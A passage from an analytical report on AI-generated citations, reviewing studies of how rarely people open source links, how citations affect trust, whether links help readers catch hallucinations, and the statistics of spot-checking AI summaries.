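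That figure may be slightly too low, because Pew counted only the first three links in each overview and found them by rerunning the searches in April, when Google may already have changed some of them. But the undercount would have to be very large for clicking to be common.

Wikipedia's readers click on citations even less often. Piccardi (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged every click on a reference in the English edition for a month and found about one click for every 300 page views. People in chatbot studies click more often, perhaps partly because they know they are being watched. The table compares the rates, including those for ChatGPT, whose users were the most engaged of any system's in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*.

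| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi | Reference clicks per Wikipedia page view | 0.29% |
| Pew Research Center | Visits to an AI Overview with a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Chatbot answers with a hover over a citation | 9.8% |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicks on ChatGPT's references | About 12% |
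| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Hovers over ChatGPT's references | About 22% |

Ding and colleagues used a generous definition of a check in their experiment. They counted any time a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, which made the page's web address appear. Even so, participants didn't do this for nine answers in ten. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never did it in the whole session of ten questions.

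People who see an overview also read fewer web pages of any kind. In Pew's data, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an overview and 15% of visits without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap remained after adjusting for each person's habits and for the tendency of overviews to appear for longer searches and for questions.

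An experiment gives better evidence of cause. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited about a thousand Americans to install a browser extension that hid the overviews for a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it opened an average of 0.38 outside pages, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. Those who saw the overview opened no outside page, adverts aside, in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for the other group. Agarwal and Sen later reported in ProMarket that clicks fell by 39.8%, close to the 38% in their first draft.

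These counts include clicks on the overview's own citations, so the citations don't make up for the loss. People who opened a page to find an answer used to see the source along the way, but with an overview they have to decide separately to open it, and most don't.

Click counts miss some checking, because a person who doubts an answer may run a new search instead of opening the citation. In May 2025, *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Their most common methods included looking elsewhere online and reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. But people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and someone who checks one answer in a hundred can truthfully claim to check sometimes.

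### What unopened citations do to trust

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned 303 participants to see zero, one or five citations and had them rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations linked to either relevant or random pages. They estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. That difference could easily be chance, because each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, although Ding and colleagues describe the increase as holding even for random citations.

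People who hovered over random citations trusted those answers no more than other people trusted answers without citations. Just seeing an irrelevant web address may have cancelled the trust that citations add, although people who hover may also be more sceptical to begin with. More surprisingly, seeing a random citation didn't noticeably reduce their trust in the chatbot's next answers.

A much larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google AI's answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They registered their design and analysis in advance. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12.

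In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also replaced one link with a bad one for some participants. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Their conclusion that references raise trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated goes too far, because they changed only one link per answer, and in five of the seven answers the replacement was a broken link. In the other two, it was a working link to an irrelevant page, which is closer to the failures in the previous section. The margin of error for those two was about 0.13 points either way, so irrelevant links could have eliminated the whole gain in trust without the experiment detecting it.

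An error they didn't plant is more telling. When they asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI included measures against deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". A reader who noticed that title had good reason to doubt the answer, yet this was one of only three questions, out of nine, on which references significantly raised trust.

People who saw references spent an average of six seconds longer on each answer, enough time to read about 24 words. A few people may have read much more and the rest nothing.

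*When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong; one recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. The screenshots included source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both or neither. These additions explained less than half a percent of the variation in people's ratings of accuracy and trust.

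Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between the indicators disappeared, as one would expect, since people who know the answer don't need a clue to it. More worryingly, before the reveal, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. They were looking at screenshots and couldn't have opened the sources, but most people don't open sources anyway.

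These experiments only modestly support the view that citations do harm by making people overconfident. The effects are small, and trust was already high without citations, at 7.7 out of 10 in Ding and colleagues' experiment. The experiments also measured what people said about trust, which may not match what they would do with the answer. The larger problem for the argument is that so few people open the links.

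### When an unopened citation is evidence

It isn't always a mistake to trust a claim more because it has a citation. A citation is an informative signal if the tool attaches citations more often to supported claims than to unsupported ones. "Supported" here means that something in the documents the tool found supports the claim, so the word can apply to uncited claims too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

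odds that a cited claim is supported = odds that any claim is supported × P(cited | supported) / P(cited | unsupported)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tools each make 100 claims, 80 supported and 20 unsupported. The selective tool cites 90% of the supported claims and 30% of the unsupported ones. The indiscriminate tool cites 90% of both.

| Tool | Supported claims with a citation | Unsupported claims with a citation | Chance that a cited claim is supported | Chance that an uncited claim is supported |
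|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 72 | 6 | 92% | 36% |
| Indiscriminate | 72 | 18 | 80% | 80% |

For the selective tool, the odds start at 4 to 1. The ratio of the two citation rates is 3, so a citation raises the odds to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. Even without opening the links, a reader can reasonably trust the cited claims more than the bare text, and has reason to be wary of claims that lack a citation.

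For the indiscriminate tool, the ratio is 1. 80% of its claims are supported whether or not they are cited, so a citation doesn't make a claim more likely to be supported. This is easy to miss when looking only at the cited claims, because 80% sounds good. The ratio can even fall below 1 if a tool cites only contentious claims and leaves obvious truths uncited.

Requiring a citation for every claim makes the ratio exactly 1, unless the tool drops the claims it can't support. The rule still helps readers who open the links, because it gives them a place to check each claim, but readers who don't open them lose the only information the citations gave them.

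In the experiments on trust, participants saw citations like those from the indiscriminate tool. Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT write each answer first, then searched Google for relevant pages. A search engine returns results for almost any text, so a wrong answer would get citations as readily as a right one, and any extra trust was unearned. The participants may have been applying a habit that is sensible with human authors, whose footnotes usually mean that somebody found a source. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A language model can easily add a link after writing an answer, so the link is much weaker evidence of research.

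Audits don't usually show which kind of tool a reader has. They report how many cited claims have support, but using the formula also requires checking whether the uncited claims have support.

### Links that hardly anyone opens

Links might be worth having even if most readers ignore them. A writer who has to name a source may take more care, and the few readers who open the links may catch errors for everyone else.

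The first of these effects is plausible for people, who risk embarrassment if someone follows up a bad reference, but about one in six quotations in medical publications is still wrong. A language model doesn't face that risk, so the pressure has to come through its developer, who can penalise bad citations in training if users or auditors find them. To test the effect directly, researchers could give one model the same questions with and without a requirement to cite, remove the links from its answers, and have judges count the errors. The closest evidence so far is discouraging, because DeepMind's GopherCite, which had to quote a source for everything, did hardly better on trick questions than the model it was built from.

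The more people read the same text, the more likely it is that at least one of them will check a given link for the rest. If each reader has a 1% chance of opening a particular link, the chance that at least one of *n* readers opens it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 95% for 300 readers, 3% for three and 1% for one. Wikipedia benefits from having many readers. According to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), its 35 million reference links received 14 million clicks in one month of 2019. A reader who finds a bad reference there can also correct the article for later readers.

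But 14 million clicks can reach at most 14 million links, so at least about 60% of the links got no click that month. Many of the clicks probably weren't made to check a claim. Piccardi found that people click references more often on short and low-quality pages, which suggests they want information the article lacks.

An AI answer written for one person gets much less of this protection. That person can report a bad citation to the company, but the next person to ask may get a different answer with different citations. The defence could be tested with records of how many bad citations users report, how many the company fixes, and whether later users get better answers as a result. A summary shared within a team has a few more readers, though each may assume someone else has checked it.

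### Why paid reviewers may behave differently

Someone approving a contract or a code change has more reason to open a link than someone settling a bet. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot conversations, cites earlier research suggesting that whether people check depends on the value of checking, the effort it takes and the stakes. As a rough rule, opening a link is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the time lost by missing it, exceeds the time the check takes. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and a check takes one minute and always reveals the error. The check is worthwhile if missing the error would waste more than twenty minutes. That justifies checking a claim about code when an error could cause a bug that takes an afternoon to repair, but not checking a football score.

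People's own accounts fit this. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% said they double-check AI answers when the subject is important or high-stakes, and 52.2% said they do so to make sure the information is accurate before they share it. Reviewers often have both reasons to check.

Pay alone doesn't get people to check sources. Ding and colleagues paid their participants two dollars each, and most of them never looked at a web address. A reviewer's incentive to check depends on whether they suffer if an error gets through. If a manager counts approvals per day and customers deal with the bugs, skipping the links makes sense for the reviewer, though not for the firm. Time pressure, which is common for reviewers with a growing queue, also discourages checking. One interviewee for *When Should I Trust This?* would normally click on a source, but probably not "in a rush".

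None of these studies observed people who had to sign off on a summary for their job, so the low click rates are weak evidence about how often such reviewers open links. An employer could find out fairly easily by logging which links reviewers open before they approve a change, and by planting a few false claims with working links to see whether anyone catches them. The planted errors would be the better test, because a reviewer who knows about the log can open every link without reading the sources.

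## Whether opening the source improves judgement

A reviewer who opens a link still has to notice that the claim is wrong. The fourth premise is that someone who opens the link judges the claim better or faster than someone without it. Several groups of researchers have tested this by giving people AI text with known errors and varying what they could open. In one experiment, the links saved time but did not improve accuracy. In another, they raised the share of correct answers from one in eight to seven in ten.

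### Planted errors in basketball reports

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online to test their SymGen reports, in which numbers link to cells in a table of statistics. They verified five reports of basketball games by hand, then made three altered versions of each, swapping one reference in each version for another whose value differed by no more than two. In a practice example, the report gives Stephen Curry 38 points when he scored 37.

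Each person judged four reports, two with links and two without, and could see the full table beside each one. Each report had an even chance of containing an error, and people earned extra for correct verdicts. They found errors equally often with and without links. Links reduced the average time per report by about 20%, from 2.50 minutes to 1.98, and people found the task easier with them. One participant wrote that checking without links was still possible but "it just took longer to find each piece of data".

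Equal accuracy is weak evidence that links don't help people find errors. Sixty people each judged four reports, and only about 60 of the 240 verdicts were on altered reports with links. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

The planted errors were also hard to catch using the links. Hovering over Curry's "38" shows that it is his team's three-point shooting percentage. But the linked cell does contain 38, so a reader who checks only the number and not its label will miss the error.

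### Hallucinations in medical notes

Kambhamettu and colleagues found a much larger effect with *Traceable Text*. They analysed the answers of 20 people, most of them recruited from a patient and family advisory council. Each answered eight questions about patients' medical notes, with both an AI summary and the full note in view. The summary had links for half of the questions.

Four of the questions were about summaries with hallucinations, defined here as statements by GPT-4 that contradicted the note or went beyond it. The other four were about summaries that doctors had validated, and participants knew this. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

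| Summary | Correct without links | Correct with links |
|---|---|---|
| With hallucinations | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Validated by doctors | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

The difference for validated summaries could be due to chance, but the difference for hallucinations is far too large for that. People with links were also faster, averaging 1.8 minutes on the questions about hallucinations, compared with 2.9 minutes for people without links.

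People without links had the note and spent longer on it, but got seven out of eight of these questions wrong. They were not significantly less confident than people with links, so they seem not to have realised they had missed anything. A reviewer's sense of having checked carefully is therefore a poor guide to whether the check worked.

The medical language probably explains much of this. In one example, the summary mentions "an abnormal heart sound", and the matching words in the note include "SEM at apex radiating to axilla". A patient could read the whole note without realising that these words describe the heart sound. The link takes them to the right line, but they still have to make sense of it.

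Links would probably have a smaller effect in ordinary use than in the experiment. The questions were about points on which the summary and the note disagreed, so anyone who relied on the summary would get them wrong. Such points are less common in practice. When Kambhamettu and colleagues had doctors review 34 GPT-4 summaries of medical notes, the doctors reported fabrications in three and extrapolations in three, so at most 18% of the summaries had either problem.

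### Passages and explanations

Neither experiment shows whether readers need the source itself or just some help in judging the claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared giving readers the source with giving them other help. They had a language model extract five facts, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three news articles about endangered animals, and then write a plausible wrong version of each fact. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the wrong one was "Alberta, Canada".

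Each of 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One group could open the full article. Another could open three paragraphs from it, which software had picked for sharing words with the answer and the question. The last group could open only an explanation written by a language model.

Irons and colleagues published the average accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. Together, these reveal roughly how many errors each group caught. Both figures include the right answers that people accepted, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers:

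accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (share of wrong answers caught − share of wrong answers accepted)

Those two shares add up to 1, which gives:

share of wrong answers caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

The last two columns of the table are estimates from this calculation. The times cover correct judgements only.

| What people could open | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
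|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be chance, but the kinds of mistake differed greatly. People given the explanation accepted nearly every answer, including more than half of the wrong ones. People given the three paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

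Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure for a reviewer, whose job is to find errors, and it would be even more misleading with a more accurate AI tool. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would score about 92% and the paragraph group 84%. The explanation would look like the better aid, although people using it would still miss about six errors in ten.

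The three groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as the location. On lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain every item on a list, and when they don't, people seem to lean towards rejecting the answer, since the paragraph group accepted fewer list and summary answers than the article group did. A reviewer who rejects a correct claim wastes some time, but that is usually better than approving a false one.

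The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model that wrote them to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. But they told participants that another AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants took a one-sided argument for an independent review. An AI that had tried to check the answers would probably have misled them less. The explanation group also couldn't open the article, so they had no way to test what they read.

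Irons and colleagues left out articles for which people had barely opened the supporting material. The study is therefore a clean test of what happens after someone opens a source, but its results don't apply to people who never open one.

### An explanation next to its sources

Most AI products show the AI's own text and the sources together. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) included this combination in a test with 80 people in five groups of 16. Each person judged whether each of 20 claims was true. The claims came from a collection that people had written using Wikipedia, with the aim of fooling others. One was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons", which is true.

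One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation from ChatGPT that gave a verdict. A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the single explanation, with citations to the ten paragraphs shown beside it. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people in each group judged correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong, including the groups that didn't see it.

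| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Cited explanation and ten paragraphs | 87% | 43% |

People took one minute per claim with the explanation alone and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. Showing people arguments for both sides removed that harm, but also most of the benefit when ChatGPT was right, because it could argue well for a false claim. It supported one such claim by stating that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, when he ranked fifth.

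The cited explanation is the closest of the five to a source-linked summary. People who used it took 2.7 minutes per claim, so it saved them no time. When the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding an AI verdict to the sources helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

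The citations led to ten paragraphs of about 188 words each. Reading them all would take nearly eight minutes at the average pace for non-fiction, so people must have skimmed, with the help of highlighted keywords. The paragraphs also lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims. A citation to one highlighted sentence might have worked better, but Si and colleagues didn't test that.

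When people who saw only the explanation caught its mistakes, it was usually because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labelled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

### Links to whole pages

Ordinary chatbot links lead to whole web pages. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such links with 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice questions after seeing an AI's answer to each one. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

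When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, links to sources raised the share of people who answered correctly from 21.8% to 31.8%. When it was wrong but gave an explanation, links raised the share from 17.2% to 23.1%. Links also helped when the AI was right. An explanation without links made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

All the scores on wrong answers are low, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a trial had answered correctly. The AI's wrong answers therefore tended to match what people already believed. A reviewer with some knowledge of the subject should do better.

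People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Those who clicked still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

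For example, one question is whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Two of the three links lead to pages about Brazil, and the third leads to a page about South America's population. A reader who opens only a page about Brazil learns that it has about 213 million people. They also need the continent's total, about 440 million, to work out that Brazil's share is 48%.

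The AI's wrong explanation for this question included both figures, or close to them. It answered "yes" and then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People rejected the AI's answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was wrong but consistent. Seeing the evidence helped, but people still agreed about 70% of the time with an answer that its own explanation contradicted.

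### The cost of checking

A theory from research on AI advice explains much of this pattern. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a route to the exit, and a person can either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

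A highlighted passage can work in the same way for a factual question. If the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that says so, the reader doesn't need to check further. Highlighting doesn't work for an overall judgement. In another of their examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible.

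Similarly, a reader can't check a comparison using a source that covers only one of the things compared. If an AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest and draws the route to that exit, the reader still needs the routes to the other two. Likewise, a link to the winning bid in a tender can't show that it was the lowest.

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its stated confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results.

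*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test because the effort needed to check the AI was set in advance. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's choice of exit, and others also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the choice was wrong. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

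In further experiments, the benefit was larger when the explanation took less effort to follow. A highlighted line is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the gain.

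By this reasoning, adding a link has three possible outcomes. Suppose a reader is willing to spend one minute checking a claim. If they could find the evidence in 50 seconds without a link and 20 seconds with one, they will check either way, so the link saves half a minute but doesn't help them catch more errors. If finding the evidence without the link would take ten minutes, they will check only with the link, so it helps them catch errors they would have missed. If the link opens an hour-long recording, they won't check with or without it.

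### How well the theory fits

In the basketball study, people would probably have checked even without links, because the table was on the screen, looking up a number took seconds, and they were paid for correct verdicts. As the theory predicts, links saved time but didn't noticeably change how many errors people found. The three paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues also fit the theory. A short news article is easy to search, so people who had the whole article also caught most errors, but more slowly.

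The links greatly improved accuracy on the medical notes, which were much harder for a patient to search. This was the largest improvement from any aid in these experiments, even though GPT-4 had added the links after writing the summary.

But effort is only part of the explanation. People without links spent about a minute longer on each question about a hallucination, so they seem to have tried to check and failed, rather than decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. A link can make a check possible as well as easier. Whether a reader needs the link to check at all depends on what they know. A cardiologist would have recognised the line about the heart sound without one.

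The results for AI explanations show why speed alone is a poor indicator of a good aid. In both experiments that timed explanations against passages, people judged fastest with explanations, but those who relied on them caught the fewest errors. Explanations made it easier to reach a decision but not to check whether it was right. This is consistent with the theory if "cost" means the effort of verifying the claim, not the effort of making a decision.

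The result for the cited explanation in the experiment by Si and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. People who saw it had the same ten paragraphs as the group without an explanation, so verification should have taken about the same effort, and they spent slightly longer on each claim. If their lower score on wrong explanations is real, the AI's argument swayed them even though they had the evidence in front of them. The theory would then need to add that an argument for an answer can do harm that the sources beside it don't undo.

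One of the theory's predictions also failed. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected that showing the route would reduce overreliance in medium mazes as well as large ones, but it didn't in the medium ones. One could always reply that a medium maze took too little effort to solve, but the theory gives no way to tell beforehand how much effort is enough. A company that wants to know whether links will help its reviewers find errors, or only save them time, would have to measure how long those reviewers take to check a claim unaided.

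### What the link has to show

Even an easy check can't expose an error that isn't visible in the linked passage. When GPT-4 invented extra blood pressure tests for a patient, the linked line showed the error. The wrong label behind Curry's "38" is easier to overlook. A page about Brazil can't confirm the country's share of a continent, however carefully someone reads it.

A tool can reduce these problems through what it displays. It can show a cell's label next to its value, or both figures behind a comparison. It can also show the source passage before its own argument for the claim, or leave the argument out. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations because people were slightly less likely to open a link when they had an explanation to read, though that difference could be due to chance.

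All of these experiments used members of the public judging sports reports, strangers' medical notes, trivia or mazes. Irons and colleagues suggest that professionals who care about the quality of their data may be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. The theory implies that links would affect professionals differently too. A lawyer who knows where the notice period usually appears in a contract can find it quickly, so a link would mostly save time. A programmer reviewing an unfamiliar codebase, or anyone facing a 100,000-word log, is in a position closer to that of the patients and can catch more errors by opening the link.

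## What a spot check can establish

The fifth premise is that a reviewer can learn about the unchecked claims from the ones they checked. This holds if the sample is random, much as pollsters can learn about an electorate by asking a thousand voters. But a reviewer can check only a few claims in ten minutes, and a small sample is much better for detecting a bad summary than for confirming that a summary is accurate.

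### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a report makes n claims, m of them are wrong, and a reviewer picks k at random to check. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k claims from n. Of these, C(n − m, k) contain no wrong claim, so:

chance of checking at least one wrong claim = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

A reviewer has ten minutes to check a report of 100 claims, 2 of them wrong. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people needed 45.8 seconds on average to judge an answer against a full news article. At that pace the reviewer can check 13 claims. By the formula, the chance that these include at least one wrong claim is 1 − (87 × 86) / (100 × 99), or 24%. With three paragraphs instead of the full article, people needed 33.0 seconds on average, which would allow 18 checks and raise the chance to 33%.

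Even at the faster pace, the reviewer will probably see only correct claims. The reviewer would need to check 30 claims for an even chance of including a wrong one, and 78 for a 95% chance. Checking 78 takes 43 minutes, so the reviewer might as well spend another 12 minutes and check all 100.

The odds improve quickly as the report gets worse:

| Wrong claims in 100 | Chance with 13 checks | Chance with 18 checks |
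|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 18% |
| 2 | 24% | 33% |
| 5 | 51% | 64% |
| 10 | 77% | 88% |
| 20 | 96% | 99% |

These figures assume that the reviewer picks claims at random. The first 13 claims in a report are not a random sample, so the reviewer should number all the claims and let a computer draw from the list. The checking times also come from short articles, each used for five answers, so people had often already read the relevant part. Each link into a long log may lead to a part the reviewer hasn't read, so checks could take longer. The experts who checked medical summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues took up to about 95 seconds per link. At that pace, the reviewer would have time for six checks, and the chance would be 12%.

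The most generous assumption is that the reviewer recognises every error they check. If they recognise each one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of two wrong claims is:

2d × k/n − d² × k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The first term adds the chances of catching each error, and the second subtracts the chance of catching both, which the first term counts twice. The table uses the values of d estimated earlier from the same experiment, including the value for the group that saw only an AI-written explanation.

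| What the reviewer opens | Checks in ten minutes | Chance of checking a wrong claim | d | Chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 13 | 24% | 0.74 | 18% |
| Three paragraphs | 18 | 33% | 0.81 | 27% |
| AI explanation | 23 | 41% | 0.41 | 18% |

A reviewer checks the most claims with the AI explanation, ten more than with the full article. But when recognition is taken into account, the AI explanation does no better than the full article.

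### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the reviewer checks k claims and finds no errors. If a share p of all the claims is wrong, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)^k. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/k, so the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k.

If 13 randomly chosen claims all check out, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 23% on the report's error rate, at 95% confidence. For 18 claims, the limit is 17%. The rule sets the limit slightly too high for small samples from a short report. For a report with 100 claims, an exact calculation at the same confidence level rules out 20 or more wrong claims after 13 clean checks, and 14 or more after 18. This is weak assurance, since 13 clean checks don't show that the report is more accurate than the average medical article, in which about 17% of quotations are wrong.

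A clean spot check is even weaker evidence because the reviewer may have missed errors in some of the claims that passed. If the reviewer recognizes a fraction d of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after k clean checks rises to about 3/(d × k), or 21% for 18 checks with a d of 0.81.

A clean sample also does little to distinguish a perfect report from a nearly perfect one. Suppose a reviewer thinks a report is equally likely to have two wrong claims or none. If the reviewer checks 13 claims, would recognise any error, and finds none, the chance of two wrong claims falls only from 50% to 43%.

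If the reviewer finds an error, the sample still gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. One error in 13 checks suggests a rate of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 36%. Finding out how the error arose is then more useful than refining the estimate. If the model misread a table, for example, the reviewer should check every other claim that came from that table.

### An error rate and one grave error

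The precision of an estimated error rate depends mostly on how many claims the reviewer checks, and hardly at all on the length of the report. If a reviewer checks 13 claims and finds no errors, the estimate is almost as precise for a report of 1,000 claims as for one of 100. The chance of finding one particular error, however, depends on the share of claims checked, so it falls from 13% in the shorter report to 1.3% in the longer one.

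To show that the error rate is below 1%, a reviewer would have to check about 300 claims and find no errors. Few reviewers will do that for one report, but a team could check three random claims in each of 100 reports. The result would help the team decide whether to keep using the tool, but it would be little evidence that the particular report a reviewer has to approve is correct. At a 1% error rate, a report of 100 claims contains one wrong claim on average, and the error could be anything from a misspelt name to a tenfold overdose.

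### Choosing claims by stakes or suspicion

A reviewer worried about an overdose should check every dose in the report. If there are ten, that takes ten checks, and the chance of catching a wrong one is d, the chance that the reviewer notices an error in a claim they check. A random sample of 13 of the report's 100 claims would include the wrong dose only 13% of the time.

A reviewer can decide which claims to check first with the earlier rule for when a link is worth opening, which weighs the likely harm from an error against the time a check takes. Rough guesses are enough to rank a payment deadline above a company's founding date. A reviewer might suspect an error when a claim has no link, gives a surprising figure, or uses a confident verb where the reviewer would expect a "may".

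If a reviewer picks which claims to check instead of sampling at random, the result doesn't apply to the rest of the report. A reviewer who checks ten doses and finds them all correct can't conclude anything about the other 90 claims, since the model may handle numbers better than arguments. Checking the most suspicious claims will overstate the overall error rate, and checking the claims that are easiest to verify will probably understate it.

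One compromise is to draw claims at random but with unequal chances. Suppose 20 claims contain figures or obligations and each has a 50% chance of selection, while each of the other 80 has a 5% chance. The reviewer will check about 14 claims, mostly important ones. To estimate the total number of errors, they count each error found in the first group as two and each error found in the second as twenty. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because a single error found in the second group adds twenty. This makes it nearly useless for one report, but the noise averages out over many.

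### Letting software choose what a person reads

A reviewer can also identify suspect claims with software that compares every claim with its source. One kind is an entailment model, which predicts whether the cited passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) used an entailment model to filter answers before anyone read them. A language model first writes an answer with citations. Software splits the answer into statements, gives the entailment model each statement with its cited passages, and discards any statement that the passages don't entail. The language model then extracts further evidence from each passage separately, and the entailment model checks that too. Finally, the language model combines the statements that passed into one answer.

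Without the entailment checks, citation recall fell from 81% to 71% and citation precision from 75% to 67%, while the answers were about as correct as before. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the checks, because the automatic citation scores also rely on an entailment model. A filter like this leaves in the errors it can't detect, so a reviewer who runs the same checker on the finished answer will learn almost nothing new.

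The other common kind of checker is an AI judge, a general language model with written instructions, like those that scored citations in the audits of web answers. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a source that is relevant but doesn't support the claim citing it. The claim is that the Taylor series, a tool in calculus, is a finite sum, but the cited textbook defines it as an infinite sum.

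One study tested eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations from one long report, with errors planted in about 60% of the claims. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the plain negations, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the sources supported. Only 18.4% of the pairs were labelled as supported, so more than half of the claims without a planted error must have been labelled unsupported too. Either the labels were strict or the original citations were poor.

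### How accurate the checkers are

The broadest public comparison is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks systems on how well they can tell whether a document supports a claim. Its score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of supported claims that a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores about 50%.

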